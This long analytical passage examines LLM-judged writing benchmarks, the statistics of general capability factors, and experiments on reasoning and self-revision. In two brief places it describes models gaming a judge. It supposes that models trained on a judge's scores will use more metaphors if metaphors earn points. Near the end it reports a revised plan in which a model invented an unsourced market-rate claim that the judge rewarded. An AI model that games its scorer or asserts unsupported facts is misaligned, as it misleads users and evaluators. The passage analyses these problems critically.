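These results determine only the gaps between ratings. The three ratings would fit the results equally well with 100 added to each, so the software needs a convention, such as setting the average to zero. Now suppose a new model, D, joins and beats A 75% of the time.

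| Model | Rating among three models | Rating among four models |
|---|---|---|
| D | – | 1.47 |
| A | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| B | −0.23 | −0.72 |
| C | −0.64 | −1.13 |

A's rating has more than halved, although its stories are the same. If every model improved by the same amount, none of the ratings would change. The ratings also can't show whether the stories are good, because one model has to come first even if all write badly.

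Mazur's benchmark uses a related method, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which assumes a bell curve and has the same limitation. Because of this limitation, Epoch AI stopped updating its table for the benchmark, which it now labels "Flawed". Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of models' capabilities, and each needs a fixed scale from 0 to 1. If it had mixed the new ratings with the old grades, a model could have seemed to get worse just because stronger ones had been added. Epoch AI therefore kept the last table of grades, which covers 50 models and dates from August 2025.

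The choice of method can also affect how the models rank. Some leaderboards use Elo, a system from chess that adjusts the ratings after each result, so the order of the results can affect the ratings. *Ranking Unraveled* warns that Elo can rank language models inconsistently. A single rating per model also can't represent circular preferences, such as when readers prefer A's comedy to B's tragedy, B's tragedy to C's romance, and C's romance to A's comedy.

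### Different tasks, judges and scales

Creative Writing v3, part of the EQ-Bench set of tests, uses both grades and comparisons. According to CodeSOTA's *EQ-Bench Creative Writing Benchmark v3*, each model responds three times to each of 32 prompts. Some prompts test skills that are difficult for models, such as humour, romance and keeping track of where characters are in a room. Claude 3.7 Sonnet grades each piece against a rubric and then compares pieces from different models. Glicko-2, a rating system related to Elo, turns the comparisons into ratings, and a big win counts for more than a narrow one.

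*WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) covers much more than fiction. Its 1,239 tasks, in Chinese and English, include financial reports, legal documents and advertisements, and many come with source material. A language model writes five criteria for each task. For a legal opinion, one criterion might be whether it cites the right clauses. A smaller model, which the researchers trained as a critic, then scores the response from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and these scores are averaged.

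A single average can hide how a judge weighs its criteria, so *HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the weights openly for each task. In its 1,302 tasks, all in Chinese, models fill in missing paragraphs, expand an outline or write from a one-sentence brief. The benchmark scores content, format and overall impression separately. The content scores cover qualities such as coherence, logic, richness and the opening and ending.

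Suppose an argumentative essay gets 8 for coherence, 5 for logic, 9 for richness and 8 for its opening and ending. With weights of 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, its content score would be 7.0, compared with a plain average of 7.5. The weights at least let readers see how much the poor logic lowered the score.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazur, original version | 500 stories, each with ten set elements | Seven language models | Average from 0 to 10 |
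| Mazur, later versions | Short stories, compared in pairs | Language models | Rating relative to other models |
| Creative Writing v3 | 32 creative prompts, three attempts at each | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Rubric score and relative rating |
| WritingBench | 1,239 tasks, mostly practical | A critic model trained for the purpose | Average from 1 to 10 |
| HoWToBench | 1,302 tasks in 12 genres | Language models and some fixed rules | Weighted average, up to 10 |

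A score out of ten depends on the judge, even though it looks more absolute than a rating. *From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also reports WritingBench scores, and five models appear under the same names in both papers. All five scored lower in the later paper, by between 1.3 and 2.0 points. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, fell from 7.0 to 5.0. Since the models were the same, the judge or the test's settings had presumably changed. But the five models finished in the same order both times, so the ranking was more stable than the scores.

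### How often judges agree with people

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 2,480 pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write fiction in response to prompts. The story with more upvotes counted as the better one. The researchers dropped pairs with similar numbers of votes and kept only pairs in which the more popular story was newer, so that it couldn't have won just by having more time to collect votes.

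Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, chose the more popular story 73% of the time. Someone who knew the answer for 46% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would be about as accurate. Several smaller models scored 56% to 60%. The best reward models, which the researchers trained on about 44,000 other pairs to predict readers' preferences, reached 78%. When they trained one kind of reward model to write out its reasoning before choosing, its accuracy fell to 72%.

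Upvotes are a rough measure of quality. The researchers read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or a clever joke, which forum readers may value more than other readers do. In another test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and a trained reward model picked the best and the worst. Crowd workers preferred its best story to its worst only 56.4% of the time. A reward model that could reliably recognise good fiction should have done better at picking the extremes, though the stories may all have been quite similar.

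WritingBench reports higher agreement than LitBench, but the figures aren't comparable. Five trained annotators compared pairs of answers to 300 of WritingBench's tasks, and its critic model agreed with them 83% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with them 87% of the time when it used criteria written for each task, but only 59% to 65% with fixed criteria. The answers came from models whose average scores ranged from 5.0 to 8.6, so many of the pairs may have been easy to judge. Annotators could also call a tie, so guessing wouldn't necessarily be right half the time.

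HoWToBench reports a correlation of 0.93 between its ranking of whole models and people's. That sounds better still, but a judge can rank models well while making many mistakes about individual texts. Over 500 independent comparisons, a judge that picks the better model's text only 55% of the time would still have about a 99% chance of putting that model ahead, because most of its mistakes would cancel out. They wouldn't cancel out if the judge consistently rewarded the wrong thing, like the essay graders who favoured length.

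Surge AI, a data-labelling company, reports that the judge for the Creative Writing v3 benchmark agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time. One of its examples is a short story about leaving school for college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. The expert counted four metaphors in the first five sentences of one attempt and called it "excessive to the point of parody". The judge gave that attempt a better score on nearly every criterion, including originality and coherence. It did mark the story down for verbosity and "poetic overload", but the other criteria outnumbered these.

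Surge AI has a rival benchmark that uses expert writers, so it has a reason to choose unflattering examples. The phrase "as little as" also suggests 43% was the worst result rather than a typical one. Still, the example shows that a judge can notice a fault and choose the faulty text anyway.

Sometimes people disagree without anyone having made a mistake. Two editors may agree that a sonnet is missing a line but disagree about whether its ending is moving. Adding more editors would make the average more precise, but it wouldn't show which of them was right. In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, Gwern complains that researchers treat such differences as noise, and gives the example of a study in which people disagreed about summaries as much as 35% of the time. The researchers took this as a reason to replace the people with language models.

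Averaging can also favour texts that nobody loves. If half the readers give an experimental story 10 and the other half give it 2, it averages 6 and loses to a bland story that everyone gives 7. A model could therefore get a high score by avoiding anything that divides readers.

But experts do agree about some texts. During HoWToBench's construction, pairs of experts independently chose the best of four texts, one from a professional source and three from language models, and agreed 96.7% of the time. Those texts may have differed a lot, and taste probably matters more when all the texts are competent.

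### What a score contains besides good prose

Much of a writing score can come from following instructions. Ren and colleagues built a test for judges on this basis. They took writing tasks with several requirements, such as topic, tone, format and length, and had a model write five answers to each, one to the full task and the others to versions with one, two, three or four requirements removed. A judge did well if it ranked the answers by how many requirements the model had been given. People recovered this order almost perfectly, so it reliably measures how well an answer follows instructions. But a better essay that ignored the word limit would have to rank below a worse one that kept to it.

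On WritingBench, the strongest models tend to score higher for following requirements than for the rest of the task. On tasks that specified a format, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 8.5 on the format criteria and 7.7 overall. The remaining criteria mostly covered content, such as depth and use of the source material. The score also depends on knowing both English and Chinese. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 6.9 in English and 5.7 in Chinese, but this difference is weak evidence of how well it thinks.

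Length also influences judgments of writing. In LitBench's original pairs, the more popular story was also the longer one 65% of the time. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A reward model trained without this step strongly favoured the longer story, and its accuracy stopped improving at 70%. As with timed essays, length may partly reflect quality, but a judge that learns to prefer length will also reward padding.

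People have similar biases. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compared answers from two anonymous models. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the site's ranking changed when the organisers adjusted for length and for formatting such as headings and lists. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard that also adjusts for how long each answer took to load. Surge AI says that voters on such sites often spend only a few seconds on each comparison and miss mistakes in longer stories, such as a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls off a chair.

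Which text an LLM judge sees first can also influence its choice. Fein and colleagues dealt with this by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results. A judge that always chose the first story would then be right half the time, the same as guessing.

A judge's preference for writing like its own is harder to correct for. EQ-Bench measures this "self bias" by comparing the score a judge gives its own writing with the score you would predict for it. Feng and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that judges favour text similar to their own when they have no human-written reference to compare it with. Their benchmark supplies one. Using several judges from different developers should also help, as long as the judges have different tastes.

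WritingBench shows how hard it can be to rule this bias out. Its critic is a modified version of Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, where several of the researchers work. Alibaba's Qwen-Max scored 8.37, ahead of ChatGPT-4o at 8.16. Qwen-Max may well have written better answers, but the critic's 83% agreement with annotators isn't enough to tell, because a gap of 0.21 points could easily come from the comparisons where they disagreed.

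A bias doesn't affect the ranking if it helps every model equally. A judge that adds half a point for metaphors will give the right order if all the models use them equally often. But developers can train models to score higher, and if metaphors earn points, some models will learn to use more of them.

### What the scores leave out

Benchmarks usually grade each text separately, so they can miss repetition across texts. A model could write 500 stories that all end with a quiet reconciliation at sunset, and a judge reading one at a time might find each one touching. Gwern calls this sameness mode collapse and, in discussing models from around 2024, said that hardly any benchmark tested for it. Mazur's random elements force the stories to differ in subject, but their plots and endings could still be similar.

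In one of Gwern's proposed tests, a model expands a summary into a story, summarises the story, expands the new summary, and continues until it produces the same story twice. An inventive model should go more rounds before repeating itself. Another test repeatedly prompts the model for whatever word comes to mind and counts the different words. Neither test measures quality, since a model could score well on both by writing nonsense, so they would have to supplement the existing scores rather than replace them.

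Factual accuracy matters little in fiction, so Mazur's benchmark and Creative Writing v3 mostly don't test it. WritingBench can test it to some extent, because a judge can compare a report with the financial statement the model was given. But the researchers let models write up to 16,000 tokens while limiting the critic's input to 2,048. If that limit included the text it was grading, the critic can't have read the longest answers to the end. Without source material, a judge must rely on its own knowledge and may accept a false claim that sounds plausible.

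Some benchmarks grade the reasoning in an essay, at least partly. HoWToBench includes argumentative essays and gives a score for logic, and WritingBench's criteria for a persuasive task can cover the strength of the argument. HoWToBench's 0.93 correlation compares overall rankings, so it doesn't show whether the logic scores are accurate. Judges could agree with people about which model writes best and still miss a false premise in a well-organised essay.

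Researchers could check this by putting errors into good essays. Feng and colleagues did something similar, altering texts in ways that should make them worse, such as adding repetition. They found that many common scoring methods, including ordinary LLM judges, often failed to give the altered texts lower scores, while their own method was more reliable. To test the scoring of reasoning, researchers could take a sound essay in favour of free buses, reverse one step of the argument without changing the style, and see whether the logic score fell. If it didn't, a high score for an argumentative essay would be evidence of good prose but not of good reasoning.

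## How writing scores correlate with other abilities across models

A writing benchmark with an imperfect judge could still help predict what else a model can do. If the models that write the best stories are usually also the best at mathematics and coding, a high writing score is evidence of those abilities, whatever the reason for the connection. Researchers can look for such connections by comparing many models' scores on many benchmarks.

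### How factor analysis works

Suppose five models take tests of mathematics, coding and story writing. The scores in the table are invented.

| Model | Mathematics (%) | Coding (%) | Stories (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 (−1.5) | 15 (−1.5) | 4.5 (−1.5) |
| B | 40 (−0.5) | 30 (0) | 6.5 (+0.5) |
| C | 50 (0) | 25 (−0.5) | 5.5 (−0.5) |
| D | 60 (+0.5) | 45 (+1.5) | 6.0 (0) |
| E | 80 (+1.5) | 35 (+0.5) | 7.5 (+1.5) |

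A researcher first standardises each score by calculating how many standard deviations it is above or below the average for its test. The standardised scores, in brackets, put percentages and marks out of ten on the same scale. She then calculates the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 0.75 for mathematics and coding, 0.85 for mathematics and stories, and 0.65 for coding and stories.

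Finally, she finds the first factor, which is the weighted average of the three tests that captures the most variation between models. It accounts for 83% of the variance here, so one number per model would summarise the table quite well. Model E would come first, even though D is better at coding.

When all the correlations are about the same size, there is a shortcut:

first factor's share ≈ (1 + (number of tests − 1) × average correlation) / number of tests

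In the example, that is (1 + 2 × 0.75) / 3, or 83%. If the three tests were uncorrelated, the first factor's share would still be 33%, and with twelve uncorrelated tests it would be 8%, so a share means little unless you know how many tests there were. Chance correlations in small samples push the share up further. To account for both problems, researchers often use parallel analysis. They run the same calculation on random numbers and keep a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the random numbers would.

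Strictly speaking, the example uses principal component analysis. In factor analysis, the factors account only for variance that the tests share, not for effects specific to one test, such as those of an unusual answer format. The two methods often lead to the same conclusion about whether one factor dominates, but their percentages aren't directly comparable.

### General factors in reasoning benchmarks

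Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor across 591 models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in their twelve tests. Ilić and Gignac described it as achievement rather than intelligence. They thought it resembled the knowledge a person has acquired, and found little evidence of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

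Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was only slightly higher for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests (0.79), than for pairs from different categories (0.68). A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as its rank on another mathematics test. But some pairs of benchmarks may have as few as five models in common, and two random orders of five models will have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. People also don't choose at random which models to test on a benchmark.

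Kearns had a much larger sample, of 4,395 open models. He used 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems on which earlier models had failed to beat the average person. The correlation between pairs of tasks averaged 0.64 but varied widely. Two tasks that involved recalling details from a list correlated at 0.93, while a task about sports and a logic puzzle about liars correlated at only 0.11.

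The first factor in Kearns's data accounted for 72% of the shared variance. This is weak evidence that models have one general ability, because the figure depended on how he scaled the scores. Accuracy can't go above 100%, and on a multiple-choice test it rarely falls far below the rate for guessing, so the same gain in ability adds fewer points near either end of the scale. When Kearns transformed the scores to allow for this, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance.

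Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, examined whether the general factor has changed over time. Across nineteen models with complete scores on five benchmarks of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and science, the first component explained 90% of the variance. He then grouped models by period and repeated the analysis on four of the benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% for models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer suggests that models have begun to specialise.

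That may be true, but the last period had only four models. With random scores for four models on four tests, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance on average, so 64% is hard to interpret. Many of the newest models also had nearly full marks on the older benchmarks, which leaves little variation for a general factor to explain. When Krakauer analysed the newest models together with the earlier ones, the first component still accounted for 93% of the variance. He acknowledges that four models can't confirm a second factor.

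Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores and found that most correlations between the remainders were negative, averaging −0.24. Removing the component would produce an average of about −0.25 by itself, because it is nearly a plain average of the five tests and the remainders must therefore add up to about zero. This weakens his interpretation that the negative correlations show specialisation beneath the general factor. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school mathematics with coding (0.53), so skill at routine problems may be partly separate from skill at very hard ones.

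None of this shows whether good writing belongs to the general factor. BIG-Bench Hard is multiple choice on the leaderboard Kearns used, and he notes that Ilić and Gignac's tests came mostly from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Krakauer's five benchmarks don't test prose either. Epoch AI's collection includes Mazur's fiction benchmark, but Epoch AI groups benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other" for these medians, so they don't show how writing relates to the rest.

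### Removing the effect of release date

Children with bigger feet know more words, because older children have both. Release date can link two benchmarks in the same way, as Epoch AI warns. To find out whether good writers are good reasoners among models of the same age, a researcher can calculate a partial correlation, which removes the part of each score that release date predicts:

partial correlation = (WR − WD × RD) / √((1 − WD²) × (1 − RD²))

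WR is the correlation between writing and reasoning, WD between writing and release date, and RD between reasoning and release date.

Suppose, for illustration, that writing and reasoning scores each correlate at 0.70 with release date and at 0.73 with each other. Release date alone would produce a correlation between them of 0.70 × 0.70, or 0.49. The partial correlation, which controls for release date, is (0.73 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.47. If scores follow a bell curve, the better writer of two random models would also be the better reasoner about 76% of the time, or about 66% of the time if both models were released on the same day.

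Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, made this kind of adjustment using the 6 July 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. After removing sparsely tested models, Zhu had 421 configurations, 96 of which had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the analysis. A configuration is a model at a particular setting, so one model can appear several times with different amounts of reasoning.

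All the benchmarks correlated positively. Their average rank correlation was 0.79, compared with an average correlation of 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's data. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date predicted about half of the variation in models' scores on that factor. The table compares Zhu's adjustment with those in the other studies and the illustration.

| Source | Adjusted for | Measure | Before | After |
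|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Illustration | Release date | Correlation | 0.73 | 0.47 |

The adjustments weakened the general pattern without removing it. Krakauer's shares correspond, by the shortcut above, to average correlations of about 0.88 before the adjustment and 0.71 after it. This drop is smaller than the one in the illustration, which may therefore overstate the effect of release date, at least for reasoning tests.

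Zhu's result is quite uncertain. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. When Zhu counted each model only once, which left 89 models, the share started higher, at 90.2%, and fell further, by 24.1 points. Zhu had decided in advance that a fall of at least 15 points would support the hypothesis, and so reported the main result as a failure. But Zhu chose that threshold after misreading a figure in Kearns's thesis, so missing it by 0.1 points hardly matters.

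Newer models have better data and training methods, and adjusting for release date removes the effect of those improvements along with everything else that changed, so the adjusted figure isn't simply the correct one. The shared trend is relevant to whether next year's models will both write and reason better, provided that developers keep working on both, but it won't help you choose between two models released in the same month. The trend can also fail between successive models from one company. By Altman's account, GPT-5.2 reasoned better than GPT-4.5 but wrote worse.

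### Testing whether a benchmark measures something separate

Zhu mainly wanted to know whether benchmarks of practical work measure anything that academic tests miss. Four of the twelve benchmarks covered practical work: professional tasks (GDPval), work in a computer terminal, banking procedures, and the use of software tools to help a simulated customer. Zhu used two methods to test whether these four were separate from the academic tests.

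In the structural test, the four benchmarks did not form a factor of their own after the adjustment for release date, because parallel analysis kept only one factor. In the unadjusted data, the first factor accounted for as much variance as 9.5 of the twelve tests, whereas a first factor from random numbers would rarely account for more than 1.8 tests' worth. The second factor accounted for less variance than a single test.

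Zhu extracted three factors from the adjusted data, although no standard rule justified doing so, so the results are tentative. The practical benchmarks grouped together, but their factor also included a test of factual knowledge and another terminal test. The other two factors roughly corresponded to academic knowledge and difficult reasoning in physics.

In the predictive test, Zhu hid one practical benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores. Dividing them into three factors and weighting each separately explained 81%. This small improvement was statistically reliable for three of the four practical benchmarks. It appeared only with linear prediction methods; the plain average did better with two methods based on decision trees, which predicted less accurately overall.

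The two tests disagree less about the practical benchmarks than Zhu claims. Zhu concludes that they gave opposite answers, but the three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average. The predictive test therefore shows that one average misses something about models' abilities, but not that practical work is a separate ability. Some of the improvement may have come from giving extra weight to the three practical benchmarks that remained visible. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four practical benchmarks at once would have been a better test.

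Researchers could run both of these tests on a writing benchmark. If reasoning benchmarks predicted its scores almost perfectly, buyers would learn little new from it, but it would be a good guide to reasoning. If they predicted its scores badly, either writing would be a separate ability or the judge would be unreliable. Zhu's data can't show which is true, because none of the twelve benchmarks tests prose directly. GDPval comes closest, since its judges compare professional work that includes some documents.

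### A general factor in creativity

*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering the question about writing. It tested 83 models on 67 existing text datasets, which it grouped into six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, stories, figurative language and humour. Stories is the largest domain, with 20 datasets, including Creative Writing v3. Each model answered up to 50 items from each dataset, with its reasoning mode off by default.

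Many of the tests involve very little prose. In one, the model lists ten words that are as different from each other as possible. In another, it explains how to straighten a misaligned desk drawer, choosing from household objects that include a coffee mug, a paint roller and a pair of pyjamas. LLM judges scored 24 of the datasets, and Beaty and colleagues corrected for each judge's leniency. Most of the other datasets were scored with fixed formulas.

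They averaged each model's scores within each domain and found a single creativity factor, which accounted for 81.5% of the variance. By the shortcut, the average correlation between domains was about 0.78. The factor also appeared when they used only the datasets scored by formula or only those scored by LLM judges, so the judges' shared tastes can't be the whole explanation. The best models still had different strengths. Kimi K2.5, for example, came first in problem solving but wasn't in the top five for any other domain.

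The 81.5% figure is for domain averages. Individual tests may agree much less, because averaging cancels out the quirks of single tests. The 67 datasets come to about eleven per domain. If every pair of datasets had a correlation of only 0.24, averages of eleven would have a correlation of about 0.78. So there can be a strong creativity factor even if individual benchmarks are only weakly correlated, and a high score on one fiction benchmark may be a poor guide to the score on another.

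Beaty and colleagues also compared the overall creativity score with other abilities. Its rank correlation was 0.55 with a set of letter puzzles, which they treat as a test of fluid reasoning. One such puzzle is to work out how "abc" became "abd" and apply the same rule to other letters. The researchers used shuffled alphabets and unfamiliar symbols to stop models from relying on memorised answers. The correlation with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, was 0.62. When they controlled for the letter-puzzle scores, the creativity factor still accounted for 76.8% of the variance.

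They conclude that creativity is related to reasoning and knowledge but separable from them. The evidence for separation is weaker if you compare creativity with a broader measure, such as Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. That correlation was 0.77 across the 74 models with both scores, although another appendix gives 0.69. Either figure is similar to Epoch AI's median correlation for pairs of ordinary benchmarks, so by that standard creativity tests are about as closely related to general capability as a mathematics test is to a coding test.

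This is the closest any of these studies comes to correlating writing with a general index of capability, but the creativity score includes the word lists and the desk drawer as well as prose. None of the researchers' three checks on the creativity factor adjusted for release date. If creativity and the index each correlated at 0.70 with release date, as in the illustration, their correlation after adjusting for date would be about 0.55 instead of 0.77.

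The creativity score may also measure something that the other tests miss. Beaty and colleagues had the models rate 1,862 creative responses and compared their ratings with people's. Models with higher creativity scores agreed more with people. This relationship was weaker but still present after the researchers controlled for the models' reasoning and knowledge scores (a partial correlation of 0.34).

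### Prompts, people and five short tasks

Beaty and colleagues used a separate set of five tasks to check whether their tests measure creativity more than reasoning. The tasks were to think of new uses for objects, suggest scientific ideas, solve design problems, complete metaphors and write short stories. Software scored the answers for novelty and diversity.

Beaty and colleagues found that telling 18 models to "be creative" rather than "be effective" raised their scores by 1.40 standard deviations of the models' individual changes, after adjusting for length. Turning on reasoning in a different group of ten models raised scores by only 0.34 on the same measure. The researchers take this as evidence that the tasks measure creativity specifically.

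The comparison is somewhat unfair to reasoning, because the first instruction asked for almost exactly what the software rewarded. Asking for unusual ideas makes the ideas more unusual, but this doesn't show that creativity and reasoning ability are unrelated. The experiment does show that a creativity score depends on how a model interprets its instructions, so a model with a low score might only need a better prompt.

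The researchers also gave the five tasks to people and, after removing invalid entries, compared 201 people with 80 models. They used Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1, to measure how consistently the five tasks ranked the participants. It was 0.64 for models and 0.42 for people, so creativity was more general in models. But if all five tasks are equally related, the average correlation between tasks was only about 0.26 for models and 0.13 for people. The models ranged from small open ones to the leading commercial systems, and such a wide range of ability tends to raise correlations.

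The five tasks also ranked models quite differently from the 67 datasets, with a correlation of 0.56 between the two rankings, even though the same team designed both measures and says both measure creativity. Ministral 8B, a small model, was 69th of the 80 models on the datasets but third on the five tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 14th on the datasets and last on the five tasks.

### When creativity doesn't carry over

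Hou, Zhang and colleagues (*CreativityPrism*, 2025) found much less consistency between kinds of creativity. They tested 17 models on eight tasks in three domains: divergent thinking (coming up with many different ideas), creative writing and logical reasoning. They report that strong performance in one domain or aspect of creativity rarely carried over to others.

The pattern differed among the 17 measures, which were divided into quality, novelty and diversity. Models performed fairly consistently across domains in quality and diversity, but novelty often had weak or negative correlations with the other measures. One writing task measured novelty by how little the text overlapped with existing text, while a mathematics task measured it by whether the solution differed from the reference solutions. There is no obvious reason why a model that avoids familiar phrases should also find an unusual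 way to solve an equation, and avoiding those phrases could even make its prose worse.

Commercial models were about 15% ahead of open models in both writing and logical reasoning, but had no significant advantage in divergent thinking. Hou and colleagues point out that developers pay much less attention to divergent thinking when they tune models. So writing and reasoning may have improved together because better-resourced developers worked on both, not because one ability depends on the other.

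Beaty and colleagues included six of CreativityPrism's tasks in their own benchmark, so the choice of tests probably doesn't fully explain why the two studies' results differ. Averaging explains some of the difference, since a domain average over eleven datasets will be more consistent than a single measure of novelty. CreativityPrism could also easily miss a fairly strong correlation, because with 17 models, an observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.79. Its results are still a useful warning for anyone interpreting a single writing score, because that score comes from one benchmark and not from an average of eleven.

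### Why models might have a general factor

A general factor is a summary of correlations, and different causes can produce the same correlations. Psychologists disagree about the cause even in people. Spearman attributed the correlations to a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on many small abilities, and that scores correlate because different tests use some of the same ones. On Thomson's view, the general factor is a real statistic that doesn't correspond to any single ability.

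Correlations between abilities across models may also have causes that don't apply to people in the same way. One possible cause is scale, which Kearns emphasises. Zhu reports that the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's data correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters. Beaty and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between creativity and the number of parameters in the 42 open models whose size they knew. It fell to 0.37 when they counted only the parameters each model uses for a given token, which in many large models are only part of the total.

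Models also learn from much of the same text. Krakauer points out that this overlap could make scores correlate even if models had no shared mechanism for solving different problems. A web archive contains essays, proofs and code, so training a model on more of it usually improves performance on all three. People share some of their education too, but they read far less than models are trained on.

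The models in a sample aren't independent either. Kearns's 4,395 models had only 64 distinct architectures. Models based on the same original tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses, so thousands of models may provide far less information than thousands of people would. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers look at and work to improve those scores with each release, whereas people usually don't prepare nearly as much for an intelligence test.

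Suppose one company can afford excellent teams for both mathematics and writing, and another can afford neither. The teams use separate training data, and nothing a model learns from one team helps with the other's tasks. The first company's models would still be better at both. If other rich companies also hired excellent teams for both, writing and mathematics scores would correlate strongly across the industry, even though teaching a model more mathematics would not improve its writing.

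## Experiments that change a model's reasoning or its writing

If good writing depends on reasoning, improving a model's reasoning should improve its writing too. If mathematics and writing scores rise together only because rich companies pay to improve both, its writing should stay about the same. Comparing hundreds of models can't show which explanation is right, because the models also differ in size, training data and age. Changing how a single model reasons keeps most of those factors constant.

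These experiments are also limited because training a model usually changes more than the researcher intended, and results from small models may not hold for large ones.

### Turning reasoning on

Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with about 8 billion parameters, can answer immediately or write a chain of thought first, depending on its instructions. In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it both ways on mathematics and writing. They also tested two pairs of larger models, but the thinking version in each pair is a separately trained model, so differences within a pair may not come from thinking alone.

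In the table, the score without thinking comes before each arrow and the score with thinking comes after it. All scores are out of 100. AIME 25 is the 2025 edition of the AIME competition, MATH 500 is an easier set of problems, and HelloBench tests long answers to requests from real users.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek V3.1 and R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 25 | 20.9 → 67.3 | 24.6 → 73.9 | 43.9 → 87.5 |
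| MATH 500 | 86.8 → 96.4 | 88.2 → 97.5 | 92.2 → 98.8 |
| WritingBench | 71.2 → 71.8 | 78.2 → 79.1 | 78.8 → 79.0 |
| HelloBench | 71.9 → 72.2 | 79.8 → 80.4 | 77.4 → 78.0 |

Thinking more than tripled Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 25 but added only 0.6 points on WritingBench. Writing scores were higher with thinking in all six comparisons, so thinking probably helps writing, but very little.

A point on one test isn't worth the same as a point on another, so the size of the gap is hard to judge from these numbers alone. But with thinking off in both models, the larger Qwen model, which was also tuned differently, scored 7.0 points higher than Qwen3-8B on WritingBench and only 3.7 points higher on AIME 25, a test of hard mathematics. Thinking showed the opposite pattern, improving mathematics scores more than writing scores. This reversal would be strange if both tests mainly measured the same ability.

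### What models think about before writing

To find out why thinking helped so little, Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in the models' chains of thought. In mathematics, the models often got the right answer by checking their work, or by noticing a mistake and trying another approach. Before writing, they mostly divided the task into parts and rarely did either.

For example, a model asked for an essay on free buses might plan to begin with traffic, then discuss the cost, and end with an appeal to the council. Flower and Hayes call this planning. The model might then do little of what they call reviewing, and write the essay without checking whether the new passengers would otherwise have driven.

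This doesn't show that more checking would help. A model can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but it can't do that with a metaphor. The researchers reply that a model can check for many faults in writing, such as ignored instructions, repetition, wrong citations and false statements. They tested this by training Qwen3-8B to look for such faults.

### Training a model to revise

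The researchers first needed examples of useful revision, which they produced automatically:

1. A language model writes a draft.
2. Another model scores the draft against a rubric and describes its faults.
3. The first model restates these criticisms as if they were its own thoughts, with phrases such as "Wait, I found that...", and rewrites the draft.
4. The software keeps the new version only if it scores higher, then repeats the process, up to a fixed limit.

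They trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 of these examples to teach it to criticise its own drafts. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model over many attempts at tasks to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The model received rewards for good final texts and for each criticism that identified a real problem, proposed a suitable solution and led to a change in the final text.

| Training given to Qwen3-8B | WritingBench score |
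|---|---|
| None | 71.8 |
| Final texts only, without the criticisms | 76.7 |
| Answers and thinking from a larger model | 78.8 |
| The same, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 80.2 |
| Drafts, criticisms and revisions | 80.7 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning that also rewards good criticism | 83.8 |

The score rose by 12.0 points, but the model could have gained most of this without learning to revise. Imitating a larger model, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, raised it by 8.4 points. Training on the final texts and the thinking behind them raised the score by 4.0 points more than training on the final texts alone, which is the best estimate of what the criticisms contributed. Before this training, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's score by only 0.6 points.

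One of the paper's examples is a plan for a shopping centre's anniversary. In the draft, a celebrity event ran from 14:00 to 16:00 in a plaza where a light show was scheduled from 12:00 to 20:00. The model detected the clash and moved the show to the evening. This correction clearly involved reasoning, and it improved the plan.

In a more doubtful revision from the same example, the model raised each celebrity's fee from 20,000 to 30,000 yuan, claiming without a source that the original fee was 30–40% below market rates. The judge raised the budget's score from 5 to 9, so it may have rewarded an invented claim.

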